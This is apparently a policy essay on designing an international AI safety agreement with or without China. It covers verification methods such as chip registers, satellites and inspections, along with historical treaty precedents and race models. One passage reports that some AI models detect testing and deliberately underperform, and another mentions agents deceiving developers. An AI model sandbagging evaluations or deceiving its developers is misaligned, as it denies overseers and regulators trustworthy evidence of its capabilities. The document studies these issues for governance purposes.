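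From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. These laws rely heavily on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, describes how legislators are building them into reporting requirements.

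At the federal level, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the order as a framework for companies to work with the government on their models' risks. Congress has passed no law that imposes any of the five conditions on frontier developers.

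So neither country would qualify. China would need to add disclosure and testing for catastrophic risk, and the United States would need a national law with a power to halt releases. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts already ask why the United States should lead the discussion of AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework.

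### Convergence or control of speech?

GCSP takes the optimistic view that American and Chinese officials share a worry about systems that their operators can't predict or control, even though they use different words and incompatible legal instruments. Successive versions of TC260's framework support this view, having gone from describing a distant scenario to describing specific behaviour that Western laboratories also report. Xi Jinping also said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

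China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It adds that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it when discussing both models that might escape control and models that might criticise the party.

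In a September 2026 essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The same essay listed six main risks from AI, including threats to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

The sceptics describe the binding rules more accurately. Since 2023, China has made rules on labelling AI content and on AI companions for minors, but it has addressed catastrophic risk only in guidance. This doesn't show that its concern is fake. The United States has not written its own concern into federal law either, and a passage about models that deceive their testers has no obvious use in censorship. A Chinese regulation requiring tests for dangerous capabilities, including in models used only inside companies, would be much stronger evidence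 of convergence than another version of the framework.

Such a regulation could quite quickly change what companies do. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, so they have little reason to run tests that the regulator doesn't ask for. The CAC already has a register, a testing procedure and the power to suspend a service. A club could ask it to add tests for biological and cyber misuse and for loss of control, and to apply them before a company starts using a model internally. The club should leave the political questions out of its assessment, or its members would reward China for censorship.

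## Could members check each other's compliance?

An exclusive club can work without its members knowing much about what Chinese laboratories do. They have to track their own chips, because smuggling would defeat the ban, but they don't rely on any Chinese promise. An inclusive club gives China chips or market access in return for careful conduct, so its members need evidence of that conduct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivals may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that the other side is doing the same, even if both fear a catastrophe.

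China would want the same evidence about the United States. Scher and colleagues, who drafted detailed inspection rules for their proposed US-Chinese halt on superintelligence, expect each country to assume the other is hiding chips. Since the United States has far more computing power, Chinese inspectors would have more to examine in America than American inspectors would in China. American companies also have more secrets that inspections could expose.

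### Tests, results and incident reports

The least intrusive check is to test a model after its release, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Testers can download the weights or buy access, then measure how well the model helps with hacking or biology. This would catch a developer that released a model above an agreed danger level, and it reveals only what customers can already see. It works today, but it misses models that companies use only internally.

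A good test result does not prove that a model is safe, since some models notice that they are being tested and deliberately do worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear treaties, under which inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. No measurement of an AI model gives such conclusive evidence of what it will do.

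Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos for safety testing, according to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. If a club that included China gave every member this access, Chinese officials could study the hacking abilities of unreleased American models.

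Members could check each other's compliance by exchanging test results. This would show whether a developer had skipped a test, but not whether it had invented a score or tested a different model from the one it released. The scores reveal little sensitive information, though the methods behind a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Some chips have a sealed area that could eventually be used to prove that a certain test produced a certain score, without revealing the model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods for readiness and found that this method still needs research before a treaty could rely on it.

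Incident reports, which Washington and Beijing have discussed exchanging, would reveal accidents that a company or government admits to. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim can report it too, so other members might catch a government that kept quiet. But no outsider would witness an agent deceiving its developers inside a laboratory. Reports might also expose unrepaired security flaws, but members could start exchanging reports at once.

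### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose secret projects that no outside test would detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person on a secret project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent with 200 people and 18 percent with 20.

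Rewards and protection would make informants more likely to report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The superintelligence agreement would ban retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent such reports, and offer informants and their families asylum. But governments might see cash rewards as paying their citizens to defect, and informants could hand over trade secrets along with the evidence.

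### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and they reveal little beyond a site's location and size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site this size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

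The 10,000-chip figure rests on one public analysis, in which a computer program found every sampled site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can help, though getting them usually requires the local utility's cooperation. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Neither satellites nor power records can reliably show whether a known data centre is training a new model or running an old one.

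The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how long a cluster would take to reach 10^24 operations, above which their agreement bans training.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very probably |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Usually, unless someone hid it |
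| 1,000 | 12 days | Unreliably |
| 100 | 4 months | No |
| 16 | 2 years | No |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in under two weeks, and satellites would probably miss it. A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, ban training only above 10^27 operations. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to reach that limit, 10,000 would need more than three years, and 100,000 would need about four months. But the higher limit would permit much more capable models.

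### Counting and locating chips

Because satellites cannot enforce such a low limit, the superintelligence agreement relies on counting chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would supervise the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken and hide it.

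New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards. This is practical because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. A cheat needs only 1,000 chips to break the 10^24 limit in two weeks, so even a small gap in the register could hide a violation. Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them.

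Location checks could reveal whether registered chips have moved. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that has moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, cannot answer a Singapore server in less than about 26 thousandths of a second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective and estimates that a worldwide server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A working prototype exists for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. However, anyone who took over one of the servers could fake the timings, and the method does not work on chips in storage.

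Inspectors could also ask for randomly chosen chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A club that included China would need a neutral office, since China would be very unlikely to send its chips to a US embassy.

A register of data centres would show each rival where the other's are, which would be valuable in a war. The superintelligence agreement allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, which makes it easier to accept, but those are also the sites where a government would most easily hide a project.

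### Inspectors inside data centres

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and confirm that machines are switched off. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to starting such inspections now, but people can't watch thousands of servers continuously.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the real servers to China, then filled a site with fake ones bearing copied labels. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking everyone's credentials in advance and making sure the machines work. A powered-on chip can also prove its identity with a secret key, which is harder to copy than a label.

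Remote video is cheaper, but AI can generate a convincing fake of a data centre in real time. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

The superintelligence agreement would give inspectors much more access than a chip count requires. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to show them all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. OpenAI would therefore have to show its training methods to a Chinese official, who could also block the run. Even though inspectors could not take data away, they could remember what they had read.

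A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires consensus on the executive council, so China and the United States could each block inspections of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no right to refuse, though Scher notes that no country has ever used its challenge procedure. The superintelligence agreement could let either council member order an inspection alone, since the annual cap would already limit harassment.

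Visits to declared sites are not enough by themselves. The IAEA relied heavily on them in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

### Devices that record what chips do

An inspector looking at a row of servers can't see whether they are training a banned model. One solution is to repeat part of the work. The operator declares what it has run and saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose one interval, rerun it on computers that both sides trust, and see whether they get the same result. They also use power meters to check whether the declared work covers everything the chips did. If it accounts for only 70 percent of the electricity, the operator has to explain the rest.

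Other designs would put a counter of operations in each chip or attach a device to the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device for the cables. It could capture nearly everything that passes between the chips, possibly including model weights and customers' data, so it would have to process this information confidentially and reveal to inspectors only whether the operator had complied.

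None of this is ready to use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around both kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most, such as built-in counters and proof of training, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four years for widespread use. By that estimate, if serious work began in early 2027, the devices would become common sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Scher and colleagues hope that fitting them to existing chips could take only one or two years if countries had already tracked those chips.

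*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes more optimistically that countries could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had enough political will. This is compatible with Ansari's ratings if governments accept human inspectors in place of the missing devices. But the devices are meant to protect secrets, so an agreement made before they are ready would expose more secrets than a later one. Under the superintelligence agreement, owners would, as a last resort, have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

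### When dangerous models need fewer chips

Scher and colleagues assumed that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which may be an underestimate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the figure at about sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that MIRI's highest figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

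Sixfold therefore seems a better estimate of progress in the best methods. But a club also has to worry about how cheaply others can match a capability someone has already achieved, and the higher figures are closer to measuring that.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If the number of chips needed fell threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 1,100 chips in two years. If it fell sixfold a year, the developer would need about 280, and if it fell sixtyfold, three would be enough. Satellites can usually find the site the developer would need today, but they could not find the smaller site.

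The superintelligence agreement has two remedies. The first is to lower its limits, which its technical body could do immediately for 30 days, but the council would have to approve the change for it to last longer. Lower limits would cover smaller clusters, though, and those are harder to find. The other remedy is the agreement's restrictions on research.

Research is even harder to police than training. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, which is too little to detect. He lists 28 possible checks, including auditors stationed in laboratories and AI systems that screen researchers' code. Inspectors could also look for new models that perform much better than expected from their training compute, since an unexplained jump might mean someone had used a banned method.

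Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether an idea that works on a small model also works on a big one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives better algorithms, so a cap on compute would slow research too. The forecast assumes that AI can't rapidly improve itself through software alone. If it could, the club would have to look for copies of a program as well as for people and chips.

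### Counting Chinese chips

A club could check a country's register of Nvidia chips against the company's sales records. For Huawei's chips, it would depend largely on records kept by Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia's location software would be no help. Even at Horinger, a site that researchers had already found, the high and low estimates differ by about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That much computing power could pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours.

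Members could check each other's compliance by counting chips where companies make them. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile factories and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. Chips are far easier to smuggle out than missiles, so inspectors would also have to follow production inside the factory.

Inspectors could use high-bandwidth memory to cross-check how many AI chips China has made, because China makes so little of this memory. For example, if each chip needed eight stacks and Chinese factories had made 800,000 stacks, that would be enough for at most 100,000 chips. Inspectors would also have to count any imported or stockpiled memory. Power meters and network devices could later monitor Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

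Beijing would have good reason to hesitate over factory inspections, which would give Washington a detailed picture of an industry it is trying to hold back. The same rule would have to apply in America, where Google designs its own AI chips and uses many of them in its data centres.

### Rules that members could check now

| Rule | Could members check it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, by reading it |
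| Keep released models below a danger level | Partly, through outside tests |
| Declare all data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Mostly, with satellites and inspectors |
| Train no model above 10^27 operations | Partly, with inspectors at every large site |
| Test internal models before using them | Only with access to the laboratory |
| Train no model above 10^24 operations | No, because 1,000 hidden chips could break the rule |
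| Do no research into more efficient training | No, because many experiments are too small to find |
| Develop only models that are proven safe | No, because experts do not agree on what would prove it |

The last rule is closest to a safety club's ultimate goal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on computation as a substitute because its authors think the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough for a rule based on proof of safety.

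Some preparation has to start well before any agreement. The same survey lists tracking existing chips, building data centres that rival governments both trust, and developing tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Until countries track their chips, each year's production adds to the number they will have to find later.

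## What happened when other regimes admitted or excluded China?

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, changed China's behavior more than the other regimes compared here. It paid China to give up harmful chemicals, and staying out would have put China's exports at risk. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on limits to nuclear exports, but still sold reactors to Pakistan. It also built its own space station despite being outside the International Space Station program. CoCom, the committee through which Western countries controlled exports to communist states during the Cold War, probably delayed China's access to some technologies, but its members often disagreed about what to ban.

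| Regime | Terms for China | Conduct before | Conduct after | Evidence that the regime made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Phase out listed chemicals, with payment and extra time | Fast-growing production | Official phase-out by 2010, then illegal production | Fairly strong |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Follow export rules | Nuclear sales to Pakistan | More reactors for Pakistan | Weak |
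| Missile Technology Control Regime | Members blocked its 2004 application | Missile sales, then a promise to stop | Better controls, but continued sales | Weak |
| Space station | No invitation, and a US ban on most direct cooperation from 2011 | Plans for its own station | Its own station by 2022 | Weak |
| CoCom | Target of controls | Little advanced industry | Nuclear weapons and satellites despite the embargo | Mixed |

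### The price of joining the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and insulating foam. They destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, so any large country that kept making them could undo other countries' efforts.

The treaty used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Under the amended text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. But members could exempt a country that met the treaty's limits and supplied the data to prove it, so a country could avoid the restrictions without joining.

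The first version of the Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person delay their cuts by ten years. It offered them no specific funding, and China refused to sign it.

Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, used interviews with officials to reconstruct the argument in Beijing over joining the Montreal Protocol. The planning commission opposed joining because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The chemical ministry feared that new factories would close. The ministry for light industry wanted to join, because China could not otherwise export refrigerators made with CFCs to the treaty's members. The ministries agreed that China would sign only if rich countries paid.

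China and India then lobbied for a fund, and had the bargaining power to get one because their production could grow quickly. In June 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

This is good evidence that the money mattered, since China said in advance what funding it wanted and joined within a year of getting it. Zhao (2005), in *Implementing International Environmental Treaties in Developing Countries*, also says the fund was key to China's later compliance. It is harder to say what the trade threat would have achieved alone. The import ban had been in force for only 18 months when China joined, and China also wanted to look like a responsible power.

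### Payment by results

China's first years as a member went badly. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94 percent above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65 percent above. Zhao and Ortolano blame vague rules, inexperienced staff and the national agency's decision to leave out local environmental bureaus, which normally enforced pollution law. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no money from the fund, and many had never heard of it.

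From 1997 the local bureaus collected data and inspected factories. The fund also began paying for whole industries at a time, starting with fire-extinguisher chemicals. China received each year's money only if it had met that year's target. It met the treaty's first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs, on time in 1999.

The freeze was a fairly easy test, because it held China to its average for 1995 to 1997, after several years of rapid growth. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns against judging a treaty by compliance alone, since countries easily comply with treaties that require little of them. But the demands on China grew, and according to its official figures, it ended CFC production by 2010. The fund kept paying for the phase-out of the next group of chemicals, with $265 million in 2011 (IISD, 2011) and up to $385 million more in 2013.

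China acted more slowly when it had no good substitute for a chemical. A 1992 amendment added methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely, to the treaty. The alternatives worked only on particular crops and pests, and the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected. China did not accept the amendment until 2003, over a decade later, even though the delay cost it money from the fund.

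### The illegal CFC-11

In May 2018, scientists reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, a banned gas, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Somebody was apparently making it again. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China, using air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan and wind data that showed where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. Too few stations cover the rest of the world to locate the remainder.

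NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, put the rise and fall as follows.

| Period | Eastern China, tonnes a year | World, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 | 56,000 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 15,000 | 70,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 | 52,000 |

Many small foam makers had gone back to the banned gas, CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought samples from Chinese suppliers online and found CFC-11 in them. It thought the treaty had contributed, because the price of the legal substitute rose as China phased it out, making the banned gas cheaper. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, adds that regulators closely watched about 50 chemical producers but could not afford to watch the foam industry as closely. They also had no equipment for detecting a gas they thought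 was no longer in use.

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation denounced the campaign group's report as baseless. By November, China had inspected 1,172 companies and admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It later bought portable detectors, offered rewards to informants and, in 2024, raised the penalties. It also invited the group to Beijing.

Exposure probably helped reduce emissions, but two findings suggest it was not the only cause. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the scandal became public. And the first inspections found two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes, less than half a percent of the extra gas escaping each year. Either the producers had already left or the inspectors missed most of them.

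China faced no formal finding of blame and no penalty. The treaty's members instead looked for places to put more monitoring stations. Since 2022 they have also asked about unexplained emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and China is again the main suspect.

### Nuclear and missile exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better comparison because nuclear technology, like AI, has both military and civilian uses. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors only to countries that open all their nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, doesn't open all of its facilities.

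China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. At the time, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, saw this as a sign that China was willing to fight proliferation. According to *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011), China agreed when it joined not to export reactors to Pakistan. It was soon planning two more at Chashma, a Pakistani site where it had already supplied two.

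China argued that a 2003 contract, signed before it joined, covered the new reactors. Other members had widely understood the exemption for that contract to cover only the first two, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*. China could have asked the group for a waiver, but the American Foreign Policy Council points out that members might have refused, and going ahead after a refusal would have been an open violation. In 2015 a Chinese official said his country had helped to build six reactors in Pakistan (Rediff, 2016).

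The IAEA approved a safeguards plan for the new Chashma reactors, which reduced the risk of the sale, but inspectors could not enter Pakistan's other facilities. The United States and others objected, but the group had no penalty to impose. The US objection was also weakened because the United States had persuaded the group in 2008 to exempt India from the same rule. China later used its seat to help keep India out, since the group admits members only by consensus.

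The Missile Technology Control Regime is a similar group for missiles and their parts. In 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In return, the United States waived sanctions over past sales and agreed to resume licensing Chinese launches of American satellites. Less than a year later, the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. China published a list of controlled missile technology in 2002 and applied to join the regime in 2004, but members blocked its application.

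China's record was therefore mixed in both the group it joined and the one it did not. In 2016 the Arms Control Association, an American research group, credited China with strengthening its export controls but still gave it a failing grade for both the reactors and the missile sales, according to NDTV. We can't tell whether membership would have improved its missile exports. Some of the improvement in nuclear controls that supporters of admission might point to came before China was admitted in 2004. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and issued nuclear export rules in 1997, after a Chinese company had sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges.

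China's missile promise of 2000 suggests that it would trade some restraint for a benefit it wanted. But the deal did not end the sales, and once members had rejected China, they could no longer offer membership as a reward for better conduct.

### The space station China built alone

A 2011 US law, the Wolf Amendment, restricts NASA's direct cooperation with China. Under later versions, NASA can cooperate only if Congress authorises the project or NASA certifies that the project would not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials linked to human-rights abuses. China never joined the International Space Station, whose partners are the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada. It launched the first part of its own station in 2021 and finished the basic structure in 2022.

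China adopted its plan for a space station in 1992 and sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, so the 2011 law can't have caused the decision to build a station. Exclusion may still have made Beijing more determined. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said his country hoped to join the International Space Station, and the law made any such arrangement much harder. But nobody knows whether an invitation would have led China to give up its own plans.

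Russia's case offers a rough comparison. In 1993 it agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines and not to give India the technology for making cryogenic rocket engines. The United States then brought Russia into the International Space Station project, and Russia contributed hardware it had meant for a new station of its own. Admission changed Russia's plans and some of its exports. However, Russia was desperately short of money, unlike China in the 2000s.

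The arrangement also became hard to enforce because the United States came to depend on Russia. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia over weapons-related exports to Iran. Five years later it made an exception because NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft.

### CoCom's delays and disputes

CoCom began work in 1950 and eventually included Japan and most of NATO. Its members agreed by consensus on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each enforced the lists through its own laws.

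Computers are probably the best example of what the embargo delayed. Unable to buy enough Western machines, the Soviet Union copied IBM's System/360. IBM had announced the originals in 1964, but the Soviet copies didn't appear until the early 1970s, when IBM had already moved on to newer machines. Copying gave Soviet users a working computer but kept them behind. Central planning and unreliable factories would have held the industry back anyway, and without a comparison case, we can't tell how much of the delay the embargo caused.

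After China entered the Korean War, it faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union did. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, arguing in part that China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union, and other members followed. Soviet help in the 1950s gave China's weapons programs a start, but Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960. Although China was poor and both blocs were denying it technology, it still reached its most important military goals, testing a nuclear bomb in 1964 and launching a satellite in 1970.

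CoCom's members decided which countries to exclude based partly on which they feared most. In the 1980s they relaxed their export controls on China, though it was still a one-party state, because they saw it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

The disagreements harmed the members. In 1982 Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments defied the ban, and President Reagan lifted it after five months. In the same decade Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly helped the Soviet Union get machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished both companies, but the tools were already in use. Countries with strict controls also lost sales to their competitors.

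CoCom closed in 1994, and its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia but not China. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes how Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the control lists, so other members have had to coordinate outside the arrangement. They can't expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member and every decision needs consensus. An inclusive AI club could avoid this problem by letting members suspend a state without that state's vote.

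### Would a payment work for AI?

The Montreal Protocol's ozone fund paid Chinese factories to switch to safer chemicals, which posed no military risk. Offering China AI chips would carry that risk, so market access would be a safer incentive. Making each year's benefits depend on the previous year's results, as the fund later did, would work with either incentive.

China would also worry about whether the payments would last. In 1994 the ozone fund was nearly $10 million short, and Chinese officials feared that rich countries were losing interest now that poorer ones had joined. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gives China a stronger reason to worry. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then began to break the deal's limits. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that a future president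 might likewise reimpose restrictions on chips even if China complied.

### Could outsiders detect a violation?

CFC-11 drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect it in air samples without China's permission. An AI training run leaves no such trace, and the closest equivalent to those samples is testing models after their release.

Even with air samples, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the publication of evidence for it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall almost 8,000-fold over those five years. An AI club would need to find violations much sooner.

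The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people. Outsiders learned the programme's full extent only after scientists began defecting in 1989.

### Would the penalty be credible?

Barrett's example of a penalty that worked comes from trade. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida oranges, which mattered to President Bush's re-election, and he lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The EU could afford to carry out its threat, and the United States did not want to leave the WTO.

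The ozone treaty's trade bans also cost members little, because they were giving up the chemicals anyway. Cutting off China's chips or AI products would cost an AI club's members far more. The ozone treaty's members did not punish China over CFC-11, even though much less was at stake. A small penalty that members would impose, such as suspending one company's market access, would probably influence China more than a total ban they might never use.

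### Are there substitutes for dangerous AI?

The ozone problem was easier than most because CFCs had reasonable substitutes, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out, and for most countries the benefits of acting outweighed the costs. People who bought new refrigerators hardly noticed the change.

Some AI rules have this advantage. A developer could leave detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses out of a model's training data and still sell a good coding assistant. It would lose little, and outsiders could test the result. A ban on training more capable models is closer to the methyl bromide case, because a less capable model can't do the same work. China and the United States would both have to give up economic and perhaps military power. No payment from a fund like the ozone treaty's would make up for that, so each government would agree only if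 it believed that more capable models endangered its own country.

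## Which design lowers catastrophic risk more?

Neither design is safer against every kind of catastrophe. Keeping chips from China can give American developers time to be careful, and it lowers the chance that a careless Chinese laboratory builds something dangerous. Admitting China could make its laboratories more careful and give Beijing less reason to fear an American breakthrough, but only if China keeps the rules. In a simple calculation with invented numbers, admission is safer if the chance that China complies is above about 54 percent. Modest changes in the assumptions move that threshold below 20 percent or above 85 percent.

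Much of the disagreement is about how a lead in AI affects risk. Supporters of denial expect a developer that is far ahead to slow down and test its models. Critics expect the country that is behind to take more risks, or even to attack. In formal models of technology races, a lead can have either effect, depending on how hostile the rivals are and whether the follower still has a chance of winning.

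### A lead can make the leader careful

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

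A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just under s − Δ. Trying to overtake is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), so the follower tries only if e × s is greater than Δ. Anticipating this, the leader chooses the highest safety level that does not give the follower a reason to overtake, which is Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

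If, for illustration, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut that chance to 20 percent. A club against China tries to increase the lead, while a club that admits China might reduce the enmity.

Denial could also increase both the lead and the enmity. For illustration, if it raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. In this model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful only if the lead grows proportionately more than the enmity.

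Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x ÷ (en − e + 1). With two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
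| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's | 67% | 42% |

In this model, ignorance is always safest, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But each team moves only once, so none can respond to what an inspection finds by slowing down or punishing a team that cheats. This limits how far the result counts against a club whose members inspect each other.

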